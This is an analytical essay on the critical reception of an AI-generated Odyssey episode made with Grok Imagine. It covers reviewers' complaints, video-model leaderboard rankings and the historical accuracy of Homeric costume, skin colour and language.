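Reviewers disliked the pictures and the storytelling, and even those who liked some of the pictures objected to the storytelling. The Guardian gave the episode one star out of five and the Telegraph gave it none, according to the Danish news agency Ritzau in B.T.'s *Musks AI-genererede serie baseret på "Odysseen" får kritik af anmeldere* (2026). Ritzau also lists Rolling Stone among the unimpressed but doesn't quote its review.

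At least a dozen critics gave their own judgements of the episode, all of them unfavourable overall. Repeated coverage makes the opposition look larger than it was. Anthony Ha's TechCrunch review reappeared in Ukrainian and Chinese, and news sites in Denmark and Russia repeated the same lines from the Guardian and the Telegraph.

### Faces and voices

Erik Kain, a critic for Forbes, found single images from the episode nearly convincing, but the illusion failed as soon as the characters spoke or moved, Il Post reports. He thought they fell into the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at something artificial that looks almost human. Overall, he considered the episode stinking rubbish, according to Lenta.ru's *Критики разгромили снятую Илоном Маском назло Нолану «Одиссею»* (2026), a Russian round-up of the reviews.

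Caldon saw "dull-eyed mannequins" who moved strangely or stood a little too still. He noticed that in some faces one feature stayed fixed while everything around it moved. The cheeks, eyes and brow usually move with the mouth when a person speaks, so a face that moves only in parts can look like a mask. A Greek technology journalist complained of vacant stares (Amprazis (2026), in *Πανωλεθρία για την «Οδύσσεια» του Elon Musk με AI*), and Quiroz-Gutierrez complained of plastic-looking characters. The Telegraph's reviewer found the episode almost painful to look at and wrote of feeling their eyes quiver at its sloppiness (quoted in Danish in Hartung (2026), *Anmelderne slagter Elon Musks AI-udgave af Odysseen*).

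The men also looked too much alike. In Сизов's translation, Ha describes one bearded face after another, each shouting a clumsy line. Only Odysseus has a name, so viewers have to tell the others apart mostly by face and voice. Anyone who confuses the man who forces Odysseus into the war with the men who sail beside him will have trouble following the plot.

WIRED's critic found the faces out of step with the dialogue, according to 凤凰网's *“纯垃圾”“毫无品味”，马斯克的AI电影被喷爆了* (2026), a Chinese report based on the newspaper Sing Tao Daily. Other critics objected to the way the characters spoke. GamesRadar+'s *Christopher Nolan can rest easy* mentions "stilted line deliveries", and Caldon describes "over-enunciated, emotionless speech". Ha criticized the writing. He had doubts about the dialogue in Nolan's film too, but thought it sounded like Shakespeare next to the episode's. New recordings could correct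 the timing and delivery, but the clumsy lines would have to be rewritten.

One X user quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez asked why the characters in a "historically correct" film were speaking English. Nolan's characters speak English too, and Ha accepted that some compromise was unavoidable. The joke works against Musk because he promised accuracy and said he was "down" for a version in Homeric Greek.

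### Cuts, geography and pace

Another X user, cited by Quiroz-Gutierrez, said the hard cuts made it more obvious where one prompt ended and the next began. A hard cut is a change from one shot to another without a fade or other effect. Almost every film has many of them, and audiences rarely notice. They become jarring when the light, the setting or a face changes in a way that the story doesn't explain.

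WIRED's critic and Caldon both found the geography confused. Film critics often use "geography" to mean the viewer's sense of where people and places are in relation to one another. When the Greeks land at Troy, for example, a viewer who can't tell where the sea is and where the defenders are standing will see only a series of unconnected blows. This confusion may be why Bradley Russell of GamesRadar+ thought the battle scene "might send you to sleep", though he doesn't give a reason.

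The A.V. Club, an American entertainment site, described the episode as more like a trailer, according to Il Post. Like many trailers, it relies on a narrator to connect moments from a long story. In seven minutes, it takes Telemachus from infancy to weapons training and the Greek army to Troy. Ha felt the narrated backstory went on forever.

The makers could have covered less. If the early scenes follow the legend of Palamedes, they include a father who has to choose between keeping up a lie and saving his child. That scene alone could have filled seven minutes and given viewers time to learn who Odysseus is and what he would lose by going to war.

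Instead, the reviewers were bored. Ha called the episode airless, with no momentum and no reason to care about anyone on screen. Nolan's film held his attention for nearly three hours, but he was checking how much of the episode remained before he was halfway through. He would have skipped it if it had been a scene in a video game, and could hardly imagine wanting another seven minutes, let alone a whole film, according to 凤凰网. Peter Bradshaw, the Guardian's critic, compared the episode to the shapes that drift across a laptop screensaver and called it the dullest and most pointless possible answer to Nolan, Lenta.ru reports.

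Short films can move people. The opening of Pixar's *Up* tells the story of a whole marriage in under five minutes, much of it without dialogue. This weakens a possible defense of the episode, that it had only seven minutes and, as a first episode, had to set things up.

Ha's opinion of the story deserves more weight than most because he gave the visuals some credit. He had expected them to look worse, and thought a few moments at sea could have passed for real actors on real water. He still found nothing to care about, so better visuals alone probably would not have won him over.

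Amprazis also objected that the episode shows events from the *Iliad* instead of the *Odyssey*. This isn't quite right, since the *Iliad* begins in the tenth year of the war, long after the Greeks have landed. But he is right that the episode shows none of Odysseus' voyage home.

### Musk's motive

Some critics thought the reason for the project was as bad as the result. Eric Hal Schwartz, in TechRadar's *Elon Musk tried to prove Grok could beat Christopher Nolan*, wrote that it had an "ugly origin" in Musk's attacks on the casting of Lupita Nyong'o and Elliot Page. He thought the episode was an argument for leaving films to people who care about telling stories, "not pursuing petty bigotries." Il Post concluded that Musk's idea of accuracy had more to do with casting than with the poem, and noted that all the characters in the episode are white. Euronews, quoted in Danish by B.T., criticized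 the episode's whiteness, odd movements, incoherent story, airbrushed look and lack of soul.

Schwartz objects on moral grounds that a film made to attack a Black actress and a transgender actor deserves criticism for that, however good it is. Schwartz also explains the weak story by saying that someone who mainly wants to win an argument about casting won't take much trouble over it.

The explanation is hard to support. Walker and Wonder Studios made the episode, and nobody outside the production knows what they thought of Musk's quarrel with Nolan. A young studio looking for clients also has a strong reason to tell the story as well as it can. Even a political motive doesn't have to ruin a film. The Soviet government commissioned *Battleship Potemkin* (1925) as propaganda, and critics still consider it one of the greatest films ever made.

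Il Post also calls the whole operation an obvious advertisement for Grok Imagine. This commercial motive is more likely to have shaped the film than Musk's views on casting, because an advertisement for a video model needs to show off fleets, armies and storms, which take time away from the characters.

Some of the hostility predated the episode. Lee's headline about racism came out before it, and Gizmodo's *@Grok, Can All the Money in the World Buy Good Taste?*, published in July, predicted "a disaster" in its subheading. David Mouriquand, who wrote the Euronews article, had criticised Musk's attack on Nyong'o's casting in January. People who dislike a project from the start may notice its faults sooner and judge it more harshly. But their dislike doesn't explain why several reviewers, including the more generous ones, described the same stiff faces and poor dialogue. Those specific faults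 are better evidence about the episode than a zero-star rating.

### The reaction on X

B.T. reported that the post had 7.6 million views by late evening on 27 October, just over four days after the release. X generally counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, so the figure includes people who scrolled past without playing the video and may count the same person more than once.

The 7.6 million views show how widely the post spread, but far fewer people probably watched to the end. The count also doesn't measure whether they liked the episode. Some people came to the video from Musk's own post, and others from articles making fun of it. Heavy Pulp's *Iliad* trailer had more than twice as many views, though the two counts may cover very different lengths of time.

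The share of viewers still watching after, say, three minutes would be a more useful figure. If most had left by then, that would support Ha's complaint about momentum, but if most had stayed, the critics may simply have been less patient than the audience. xAI does not seem to have published any such figure.

The comments journalists quoted were mostly insults. Euronews quoted people calling the episode "garbage" and an "utter waste of time and money like most of Musk Inc." B.T. quoted "AI slop", and Russell quoted "soulless" and "terrible". Lenta.ru and 凤凰网 also quoted users who called the episode soulless, but the three reports could be quoting three different people or one person whose comment was translated twice.

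According to 凤凰网, the phrase "pure garbage" in Euronews's headline came from Fred Lambert. Lambert is editor-in-chief of Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles that covers Musk's car company, Tesla. He also said that Musk had no taste. These remarks are one journalist's opinion and are little evidence of how ordinary viewers reacted.

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some users complained that the video was still recognisably AI-generated and that conventional film-making would have improved it. A user quoted by Hartung said that a cartoon would be more realistic. That is hard to reconcile with the reviews by Kain and Ha, who both thought that parts of the episode looked nearly real.

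These comments are not a representative sample of viewers, because people who feel strongly are more likely to reply, X puts some replies above others, and journalists tend to choose the most vivid ones they see. Quiroz-Gutierrez quoted or linked to four critical posts and one favourable one, but that ratio doesn't measure the share of viewers who disliked the episode. The replies were probably mostly hostile, since several journalists looked at them and all reported mostly criticism, but the opinion of viewers who wrote nothing is unknown.

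Musk, xAI and the makers do not appear to have answered the critics. Il Post reports that when a WIRED journalist asked the Grok chatbot whether the episode was historically accurate, it said no, but that is not a statement from xAI.

### What a better film would answer

The critics objected to the episode, to Musk and his company, and to AI film-making in general. A better second episode would address only some of these objections.

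| Objection | Target | Would a better film answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stiff, similar faces and lips out of step with speech | The episode | Yes |
| Clumsy lines, long narration, abrupt cuts and no momentum | The episode | Yes |
| English dialogue in a "historically accurate" film | Musk's promise | Only if the characters spoke ancient Greek |
| The project began as an attack on Nolan's casting | Musk | No |
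| The episode is an advertisement for Grok Imagine | xAI | No, though viewers might mind less |
| AI cannot replace film-makers | AI film in general | Yes, if software did their work |
| AI films have no author and no artistic value | AI film in general | Only in part |

Some complaints could belong in more than one row. A user who says the video still looks AI-generated may find the look ugly, in which case better pictures would help, or may object to any use of AI in films. A film that nobody could recognise as AI-generated might make someone who objects to AI itself angrier, because they would feel deceived.

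Another X user wrote that, judging by the finished product, AI could never match the talent of actors, writers, directors and editors. One seven-minute episode is too little evidence to show what AI could never do. Even a very good second episode wouldn't settle whether AI can replace film-makers if Walker and his colleagues had written and edited it, since people would still have done much of the work.

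According to Hartung, Bradshaw argued that the episode's value, if it had any, was to underline that nobody thinks AI has artistic value, only economic value. This is wrong, since Jacob Adler, for one, made *Total Pixel Space* because the idea interested him. Bradshaw's claim is more plausible if he means the companies that pay for AI films, because Wonder's investors talk a great deal about speed and cheap production. But a film that moved people would be evidence that AI film-making can also have artistic value, whatever the investors wanted.

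In July, Den of Geek's *Elon Musk’s AI Odyssey Redo Should Kill AI Movie Talk* argued that Nolan's film is inaccurate and that this "is exactly why AI could never make it." Caldon, who disliked Robert Pattinson's performance and the film's heavy editing, similarly thought that only people could have produced such faults, and he enjoyed arguing about them. On this view, an adaptation is interesting because of what a particular person does with the story.

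However, someone using a video model can also make personal choices. If Walker or a colleague chose to begin the episode before the war, that is as much a person's interpretation of the story as any of Nolan's changes. The objection would be stronger if a chatbot had made that choice.

Caldon went further and wrote of the episode, "Nobody made it, so what's there to discuss?" He thought an AI work could only be a literal version of its prompt and could never have different interpretations. The credits contradict his claim that nobody made the episode, because they name a director and a studio. It is also doubtful that the episode is only a literal version of its prompt, since the prompt leaves many details to the model. But Caldon could reply that nobody meant anything by those details, so there is nothing in them to interpret.

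## The case that the episode is a step forward

Quiroz-Gutierrez found some X users who called the episode a good step forward for AI-generated video, despite its shortcomings. One admitted that much still had to improve, but was confident that "there will be growth."

Hardly anyone has argued at length that the episode is a step forward. The coverage names no AI film-maker or researcher who defended it. The closest its makers came to a defence was the slogan in a Wonder Studios post, "Homer didn't have Grok. We do." The best support for the view comes from critics who disliked the episode and from how fast the tools have improved.

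A defender would compare the episode with AI video from 2024 or 2025 rather than with Nolan's film, which had $250 million, a crew of thousands and more than a century of film-making technique behind it. A dull film can still be much better than anything the same kind of tool could have produced two years earlier. When the Lumière brothers showed their first films in 1895, each lasted less than a minute, and one consisted of workers leaving a factory. A good stage play of the same year told a far better story, but that was a poor guide to what cinema would become. Musk invited the comparison with Nolan, so critics were entitled to make it, but it tests his promise and is weak evidence of where the technology is heading.

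### What hostile reviewers conceded

Hawking (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk’s AI-Generated ‘Odyssey’ Is Here to Save Western Civilization* that the episode was "not a good film in the slightest," but said it showed how far AI video had come since its laughable early days only a couple of years before. He found the landscapes realistic, though the wide shots were rough, and noted that everyone had the correct number of fingers. He meant this as faint praise, but extra and fused fingers were a notorious fault of earlier image and video models, and a reviewer in 2024 might well have seen them.

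Vargas (2026), in *Grok’s Odyssey is seven minutes of nothing happening beautifully*, granted that Grok Imagine could create ancient landscapes, but found the faces interchangeable and the performances robotic. Ha thought some moments at sea could pass for real and found the episode more impressive than other videos Musk had posted recently. Ammon News' *Grok releases the first seven minutes of its AI-generated ‘Odyssey’* (2026) reprints Ha's review in full.

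These concessions are good evidence because the reviewers had no wish to flatter Musk, but they are narrow. The reviewers praised the sea, the scenery and (in Kain's case) single images, while their complaints were about scenes of people moving and speaking. Ha was also comparing the episode with his own low expectations, which are an easier standard to meet than the best AI video of 2025.

The *Odyssey* clip that Musk shared in July, with its foam earplugs, is an imperfect baseline for judging the model's progress. xAI updated the model between that clip and the episode, but different people made the two, and Heavy Pulp may simply have missed a mistake that Walker would have caught.

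### Grok Imagine's versions

Grok Imagine gained most of its film-making features in about a year. In November 2025 an early tester showed a 15-second clip and said users would soon be able to choose lengths of 6, 10, 12 or 15 seconds, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Imagine Unveils 15-sec Clips As A Tester Posts Game-Like Scenes*. Version 1.0 followed in February 2026. Users soon joined its clips into short films, including a 50-second one in which an android wakes up, flies over a landscape and plays the cello. But TechSpot noticed lip movements were still a problem, even in xAI's own demonstrations, and Oliver Campbell, who works for the games company Capcom, found that his clip became "very messy" at ten seconds.

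xAI promised clearer, better-synchronised speech and fewer distortions in version 1.5, which came out in June. Reference images and reusable voices followed in July. On 5 September xAI also made a Video 1.5 agent available on the web and on phones. The blog of the retailer Basenor described it as an attempt to improve the coherence of stories and the continuity between shots, which are two of the things reviewers complained about seven weeks later.

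| Date | Version | Longest clip | Highest resolution | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Tester's preview | 15 seconds | "HD" | Choice of clip lengths, promised |
| February 2026 | 1.0 | 10 seconds in the app, 15 for developers | 720p | Better sound |
| June 2026 | 1.5 | 15 seconds | 720p | Better motion and speech, faster generation |
| July 2026 | 1.5 with references | 15 seconds | 1080p | Up to seven reference images, consistent voices |
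| November 2026 | 1.5, latest documentation | 15 seconds | 1080p | Up to 14 reference images, control of the last frame |

The maximum clip length was 15 seconds at both the start and end of this period, though clips may be shorter in practice. *Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Is Now Available*, a notice from AdGreetz, which offers the model to its customers, recommends five to eight seconds for the most stable results. xAI has improved sharpness, sound and control over what appears much more than the length of a continuous shot.

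### How the rankings work

xAI's descriptions of its own product are advertising, so independent rankings are a better guide. Two sites publish well-known ones: Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, and Arena (2026), formerly called LMArena. Both rely on blind votes by people. Two models receive the same prompt, for example a request for a wooden ship in a storm, and each makes a clip. A voter watches both without knowing which model made which, and picks the better one. In an image-to-video ranking the models also start from the same picture.

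The site then turns many such votes into a score for each model, using a version of the Elo system from chess. Beating a highly rated model raises a score more than beating a weak one. Only the difference between two scores has a meaning. If model A has a score of *a* and model B a score of *b*, the formula predicts that A will win this share of the votes:

1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400))

When two models have equal scores, voters should prefer each about half the time. They should prefer a model with a 100-point lead about 64% of the time, and one with a 400-point lead about 91%.

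The table gives Grok Imagine's results over 2026. Scores from different rankings are on different scales, even when the rankings are on the same site. The June figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* and the August figure from its *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*.

| Ranking | Date | Grok Imagine | Leader's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, image-to-video | 6 March | 1st, 1,404 | 1,404 |
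| Arena, image-to-video | 1 December | 11th of 51, 1,453 | 1,510 |
| Arena, text-to-video | 6 March | 6th of 37, 1,358 | 1,381 |
| Arena, text-to-video | 12 May | 8th of 39, 1,357 | 1,457 |
| Artificial Analysis, text-to-video, silent | June | 4th, 1,233 | 1,357 |
| Artificial Analysis, text-to-video, with sound | June | 11th of 23, 1,078 | 1,211 |
| Artificial Analysis, image-to-video, with sound | August | 4th, 1,111 | 1,191 |

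Grok Imagine began the year at or near the top of the video rankings. Version 1.0 came first in both of Artificial Analysis' main video rankings when it was released, according to *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator*. In March, Grok Imagine led a Google model on Arena by two points, which is less than the margin of error.

By December, version 1.5 scored higher than xAI's best model had in March, but it had dropped to eleventh place because competitors had improved faster. The new leader, Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, was 57 points ahead, which means voters would choose its clip over Grok Imagine's about 58% of the time. Most people would struggle to notice such a small difference in a single pair of clips. So the episode's makers used a good model, though probably not the best one available.

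The June results also suggest a weakness in sound. The earlier Grok model placed fourth when voters watched clips without sound and eleventh when the clips had sound. Version 1.5 did better in August, but in a different ranking, so its result doesn't prove that xAI solved the problem.

### How fast AI video is improving

The text-to-video ranking from March still included some old models, so it allows a rough comparison over time. An open model from the start-up Genmo, released in late 2024, scored 999 against Grok Imagine's 1,358. By the formula, voters would prefer Grok Imagine's clip about 89% of the time. This supports the episode's defenders, since the tool used to make it belongs to a clearly better generation than that of two years before.

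Progress over the past year looks slower. In LMArena's *Image-to-Video Arena* (2025), the best model had a score of 1,402 on 12 December. A year later the best model had 1,510, which implies that voters would prefer it to the older one about 65% of the time.

This estimate assumes that the scale stayed the same as new models joined. xAI's text-to-video score moved by only one point between March and May, although its vote count more than tripled, which is some evidence that the scale is stable over short periods. It could have drifted further over a year. The score also doesn't show how much better the winning clip was. Voters might prefer a model 65% of the time because its clips are slightly sharper, or because it avoids a serious mistake that the other model often makes.

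### From better clips to better stories

The favourable case is weakest when it treats better clips as evidence of better films. Arena voters judge a few seconds of video on how it looks and moves and whether it matches the prompt, so a model could gain 100 points without making anyone care more about its characters. A clip of Penelope handing over the toy horse can win because her hands and the grain of the wood look right, but whether a viewer minds that Odysseus is leaving depends on earlier scenes, which the voter hasn't seen.

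Hawking's description of the episode fits this closely. Odysseus hits a table in anger, the Greeks shout "vengeance!" because they want it, and an overconfident joker vomits over the side of a ship. Any of these moments would do well as a separate clip because the viewer understands it at once. Hawking thought that together they alluded to a story without trying to tell it, and that looking cinematic was very different from being worth watching.

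Defenders can reply that better tools remove obstacles that have kept directors from telling stories properly. If Walker wanted a two-minute argument between Odysseus and the man who has come to take him to war, with version 1.0 he would have had to join at least eight clips, and the faces and voices might have changed at every join. That gives a director good reason to cut away early and let a narrator explain the rest. Reference images and fixed voices make the long scene more practical. Control over the last frame, which was in the documentation by November, makes it easier to match one clip to the next.

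Faster generation also helps, because a director can try more takes in an afternoon. According to xAI, the fast edition of version 1.5 makes a six-second clip at 720p in about 25 seconds, down from more than 40. But version 1.5 costs developers $8.40 per minute of video at 720p, at the price listed in late November, up from $4.20 per minute for version 1.0.

This reply is partly convincing. A better model could reduce many of the faults that reviewers found, such as stiff faces and changing accents, and a director can't build a scene around a face that viewers find unpleasant to watch. But the reply shows only that good scenes are getting easier to make. Someone still has to write them, and the rankings give no evidence that the writing in AI-generated films is improving as fast as the look of the clips.

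### Whether there will be growth

The prediction of growth also assumes that companies will keep working on the tools. After OpenAI announced in March that it was ending its video product, Sora, Musk wrote that the next Grok Imagine would be "epic" and that xAI was "doubling down," as Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI ‘Doubling Down’ on AI Videos After OpenAI Nixes Sora* (2026) reports.

Less than eight months later, and about three weeks after the episode came out, the company laid off most of the Grok Imagine team. The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* puts the number at around 60, citing people familiar with the situation. According to 界面's *SpaceX AI据悉在Grok Imagine视频团队裁员60人* (2026), a Chinese report of 13 November, a few employees stayed to keep the tool running, and the company now prioritizes coding tools and an agent called Grok Bot. The tool remained open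 to users. The next day, the Grok Imagine team announced that people could create images and videos inside the main Grok assistant, according to TecStudio's *Grok reúne criação de imagens e vídeos no mesmo assistente* (2026). This changes where people find the tool but doesn't by itself improve the videos.

The X users Quiroz-Gutierrez described were talking about AI video in general, which makes their forecast much safer. Ten models from several competing companies ranked above Grok Imagine on Arena at the start of December. The third-placed one, MiniMax H3, is an open model, so others could still download and run it even if its maker lost interest. Wonder Studios could make a second episode with any of the ten, but xAI would have little reason to promote it, since the series exists to show what Grok Imagine can do.

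## Can a film of the Odyssey be historically accurate?

Musk promised a film that would be "historically accurate and true to the art of Homer". A film-maker may have to choose between the two, because Homer is an unreliable guide to the period in which the story is set. "Accurate" could mean faithful to the poem's text, to that period, to the society in which the poem took shape centuries later, or to the way ancient Greeks pictured the heroes.

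The choice even affects what Odysseus wears. Numbers such as 19.225–234 give the book and lines in the Greek text of the *Odyssey*, unless another poem is named.

| Accurate to | Period | What Odysseus might wear |
|---|---|---|
| Homer's text | No single period | A purple woollen cloak, a gold brooch and a shining tunic (19.225–234) |
| The age of the story | 13th or 12th century BCE | Bronze armour and a helmet covered in boars' tusks |
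| The poet's own society | 8th or 7th century BCE | A high-crested helmet and a bell-shaped bronze breastplate, like a set from a grave at Argos |
| Later Greek art | 5th century BCE onwards | A cone-shaped cap |

### A poem from several periods

*Black Achilles* (Whitmarsh, 2018), a classicist's essay on how the Greeks saw skin colour, dates any real siege behind the Trojan War to the 13th or 12th century BCE and the present form of the poems to the 8th and 7th. In the earlier period, the Late Bronze Age, Greece had palaces whose scribes kept accounts on clay tablets. The palaces fell around 1200 BCE, and the Greeks then had almost no writing until they adopted the alphabet in the 8th century. For some four centuries, singers passed the stories on by word of mouth and could add details from their own time.

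The description of one real Bronze Age object survived this process. In the *Iliad*, Odysseus goes on a night raid in a leather helmet covered with rows of boars' tusks (*Iliad* 10.260–265), and archaeologists have found helmets of this kind. This is the only undisputed description of a Bronze Age artefact in the *Iliad* or the *Odyssey*, according to Spencer McDaniel, who has a master's degree in ancient Greek and Roman studies (*An Ancient Historian’s Breakdown of Christopher Nolan’s ‘The Odyssey’*, on the blog Tales of Times Forgotten, 2026).

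Iron belongs to a later period. Homer's warriors fight mostly with bronze. McDaniel says that their tools are always iron, but the axe Calypso gives Odysseus to build his raft is bronze (5.234–235). Still, when Odysseus blinds the Cyclops, the poet compares the hissing eye to a hot axe that a smith plunges into cold water, and adds that this gives iron its strength (9.391–394). The comparison only works for an audience that has seen ironworking.

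The poet of the *Iliad* also knew that heroes had once taken chariots to war, but seems not to have known how they used them. According to McDaniel, Bronze Age archers shot from their chariots, while Homer's heroes ride to the battle and get off to fight. The kings in the poems rule small, insecure realms without scribes, and neither poem mentions the Hittites, the great Bronze Age power in what is now Turkey.

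McDaniel concludes that nobody can make a "historically accurate" *Odyssey*. That is right if "accurate" means reconstructing one real period, because a film with palace scribes and no iron would contradict the poem. But some films can be closer to the evidence than others. Ilan Davidowitz suggests a looser standard, "historical authenticity", in *The Odyssey (2026) Has a Historical Accuracy Problem (But Not That One)*, a post on the Classical Association of New England's blog. He asks whether the costumes and objects feel like they could belong to the Bronze Age, and whether departures from it serve the story.

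### Helen's white arms and Odysseus' dark skin

The X user whom Musk answered in January called Helen "fair skinned, blonde". Homer gives some support to "fair skinned" and none to "blonde".

Homer calls Helen "white-armed" in both poems (*Iliad* 3.121; *Odyssey* 22.227). He says she has lovely hair but never gives its colour. The golden hair comes from later poets such as Sappho, who called her *xanthē*, "golden" or "fair", as noted in a column published by ArcaMax.

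"White-armed" is a stock phrase that Homer uses most often for the goddess Hera. In the *Odyssey* it even describes the enslaved women in Odysseus' house (19.60). The archaeologist Michael Shanks, in *Christopher Nolan's Odyssey* (2026), therefore treats it as a conventional way of saying "beautiful" rather than as evidence about Helen in particular.

Musk's side can fairly reply that a stock phrase for beauty still shows what people found beautiful, as the blog essay *Nolan, Homer, and the Aesthetic of Whiteness* (2026) argues. The essay also cites the passage where Athena makes Penelope whiter than sawn ivory so that the suitors will admire her (18.196). Whitmarsh notes that Greek artists also often painted women much lighter than men. So Homer's audience probably imagined Helen as pale, and Nolan's casting of Lupita Nyong'o departs from that.

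This doesn't mean that the Greeks thought of themselves as white. Whitmarsh explains that pale skin was an ideal for women, and that calling a man white meant calling him effeminate. Homer's Odysseus is dark. When Athena ends his disguise as an old beggar, he becomes *melanchroiēs* again, with a dark beard (*Odyssey* 16.172–176), which implies that this is his normal complexion. Whitmarsh translates the word as "black-skinned" and McDaniel as "dark-skinned". Emily Wilson, whose 2017 translation Nolan has cited as an inspiration, chose "tanned".

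Andrade (2026), in *The Odyssey of Helen's skin colour*, discusses a closely related word that the historian Herodotus used for the Egyptians and for the Colchians, who lived by the Black Sea. He argues that it meant relatively dark and could cover olive or tanned skin, while the Greeks had a separate word, *Aithiops*, for peoples further south in Africa. "Tanned" or "olive" also suits Odysseus best, because Athena is restoring his health and youth, and nobody in the poem remarks that he looks different from other Greeks. McDaniel thinks the text allows a Black Odysseus without requiring one. Odysseus's hair is harder to picture, because it is compared to a hyacinth in book 6 and called *xanthos*, which can mean anything from yellow to brown, in book 13.

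The herald Eurybates is a better candidate for someone who looked unusual. In book 19 the disguised Odysseus has to convince Penelope that he once met her husband, so he describes Eurybates as round-shouldered, dark-skinned and woolly-haired (19.246–247). The description works as proof only if Eurybates was easy to recognise, though his shoulders or hair alone could have made him so. Whitmarsh suggests the poem may also have made him dark-skinned because it says he and Odysseus thought alike, and early Greek poetry associated darkness with cunning.

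McDaniel also counts the Ethiopians, whom the god Poseidon visits at the start of the *Odyssey* (1.22–25), as Black. Whitmarsh is more cautious, because Homer puts them at both the eastern and western ends of the earth and never describes them.

Ancient DNA gives a better idea of the population. Whitmarsh cites a study of 19 people who lived in mainland Greece and Crete between about 2900 and 1200 BCE, which found broad genetic continuity with modern Greeks. He infers that ancient Greeks looked much like modern ones, though those of the Bronze Age may have been darker. He thinks Homer's warriors looked like neither David Gyasi, the Black actor who played Achilles in a 2018 BBC series, nor Brad Pitt, who played him in *Troy*.

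A casting rule based strictly on Homer would therefore exclude Nyong'o, but it would also require Odysseus to be darker than his wife and Helen's husband, Menelaus, to be *xanthos*, as Homer regularly calls him. That would also rule out Nolan's choices for these parts, the fair-skinned Matt Damon and the dark-haired Jon Bernthal.

Andrade defends Nyong'o's casting on the simpler ground that Helen is a mythical figure whom artists have always reimagined. But he accepts conservatives' complaint about fairness, which doesn't depend on what Homer meant by "white-armed". He points out that progressives have themselves insisted on a close ethnic match between actor and character for some films, such as *Crazy Rich Asians*.

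### Ships, armour and clothes

Several classicists and archaeologists have published assessments of Nolan's film, but none appears to have assessed the xAI episode. The comparison therefore has to rely on what the episode's reviewers noticed.

**Ships.** Nolan's film uses a modern replica of a Viking longship as Odysseus' ship because it was already seaworthy, according to Den of Geek's *Homer and History Experts Explain What’s Missing in Christopher Nolan Movie*. McDaniel notes that such ships appeared more than 1,500 years after the *Odyssey*. But Claire Lyons, a curator at the Getty Villa museum, told Migdol and Suaya (2026), in *What Scholars of Antiquity and Ancient Myth Really Thought of The Odyssey*, that the tall bow and stern worked well enough for the merchant ships seen in Bronze Age art.

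The round shields along the rails of the episode's ships may also remind viewers of Vikings, but they aren't necessarily a mistake. An Assyrian relief from about 700 BCE shows Phoenician ships with shields in the same place. Homer calls ships black and sometimes "red-cheeked" (9.125), probably because of paint on their bows, and a designer could follow that description in either film.

Nolan's Agamemnon wears black armour that many people compared to Batman's. Nolan defended it by saying that the Mycenaeans, the Greeks of the Late Bronze Age, made daggers of blackened bronze, and that such an expensive material would show Agamemnon's rank (TheWrap's *Christopher Nolan Defends ‘The Odyssey’ Armor From History Critics*). The daggers are evidence for the armour's colour but not for its shape.

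Davidowitz was harsher about the ordinary Trojan soldiers. He compared them with Bronze Age equipment, including a suit of bronze armour found at Dendra in Greece in 1960. He argued that a designer who cared about the period would want plenty of bronze, some bone, large shields and a heavy outline, and he thought Nolan's Trojans, dressed in white with tiny shields, failed badly. He preferred the costumes in *Troy*, which Musk also admires, although he otherwise mocks Musk. The Dendra armour is itself an imperfect model, because it dates from the 15th century BCE, some two centuries before the date usually given for the Trojan War.

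The episode would probably do poorly by Davidowitz's standard too. Reviewers describe brown tunics, mud and round shields, and don't mention boars' tusks or gleaming bronze, though they may have left out details a specialist would have noticed.

Greek and Roman artists set a precedent for ignoring historical accuracy, usually giving Homer's heroes the clothes and weapons of their own day. McDaniel shows a Roman mosaic of Agamemnon and Odysseus in Roman armour. Nicole Budrovich, also of the Getty, said that Nolan's version uses the language of modern superheroes. Its Batman-like Agamemnon is therefore in keeping with the ancient practice.

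Several of Nolan's characters wear trousers, which the Greeks considered barbarian. The episode's tunics are at least the right kind of garment, but its Odysseus wears brown, and Homer's dresses far more splendidly. His gold brooch shows a hound gripping a fawn, and his tunic shines like the skin of a dried onion.

The brooch is a point in Nolan's favour. In his film, Penelope gives Odysseus a distinctive brooch and tells him always to wear it, so that she can test anyone who claims to have met him. McDaniel treats the brooch as Nolan's addition, but it is in the poem, where the disguised Odysseus describes it to Penelope and she remembers fastening it to his cloak herself (19.255–257). Nolan added only that she planned the test in advance.

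Odysseus' hall in Nolan's film, with its hearth and two rows of columns, resembles the great halls of Mycenaean palaces, and the throne is modelled on one from Knossos in Crete. Penelope weaves on an upright loom with hanging weights, the correct type for ancient Greece. She also weaves in the episode, but the reviews don't describe her loom or the house.

### Which language the characters should speak

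The complaint about English dialogue is a stronger objection to Musk's promise, taken literally, than to Nolan's. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that Nolan promised only what he called "the best speculation" about the past.

McDaniel argues that if a film has to be in English, every kind of English is equally anachronistic, so the narrator's British accent is no closer to Homer than the American accents in Nolan's film. A review quoted in *Elon Musk Unveils a De-Queered, Unwoke AI Version of The Odyssey* (Ellerton, 2026) said the narrator's accent would be familiar from fantasy video games, so it may sound ancient to viewers mainly because of how other entertainment has used it.

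The classicist Emily Hauser defended the slang in Nolan's film, telling Den of Geek that Greeks heard Homer as spoken language and that it wouldn't have sounded foreign or archaic to them. The second claim is doubtful, because Homer's Greek is a poetic mixture of dialects and old forms that no community used in daily life. But she is right that stiff, old-fashioned English is not automatically more faithful.

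The Homeric Greek version that Musk welcomed would be true to the text but wrong for the Bronze Age, when people spoke an older form of the language. Scholars know that form mostly from the palaces' administrative records, which would be little help in writing intimate dialogue.

### Changes to the story

Nolan leaves out much of Homer, including the whole visit to the Phaeacians. *‘Everybody’s a sucker for a dog’* (Italie, 2026) reports that the translator Daniel Mendelsohn thought the hero had lost his cleverness and humour and become another of Nolan's guilty, haunted men. Nolan's Odysseus is also kinder than Homer's. He spares some of the suitors and doesn't order the killing of the enslaved women who had slept with them.

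Hauser, for example, objected to cutting the "Nobody" trick because it shows how clever Odysseus is. In the poem, Odysseus tells the Cyclops that his name is "Nobody". When Odysseus blinds him, the neighbours ask who is hurting him. The Cyclops answers "Nobody", so they go away. The trick is also a pun in Greek, since one form of "nobody" sounds like the word for cunning.

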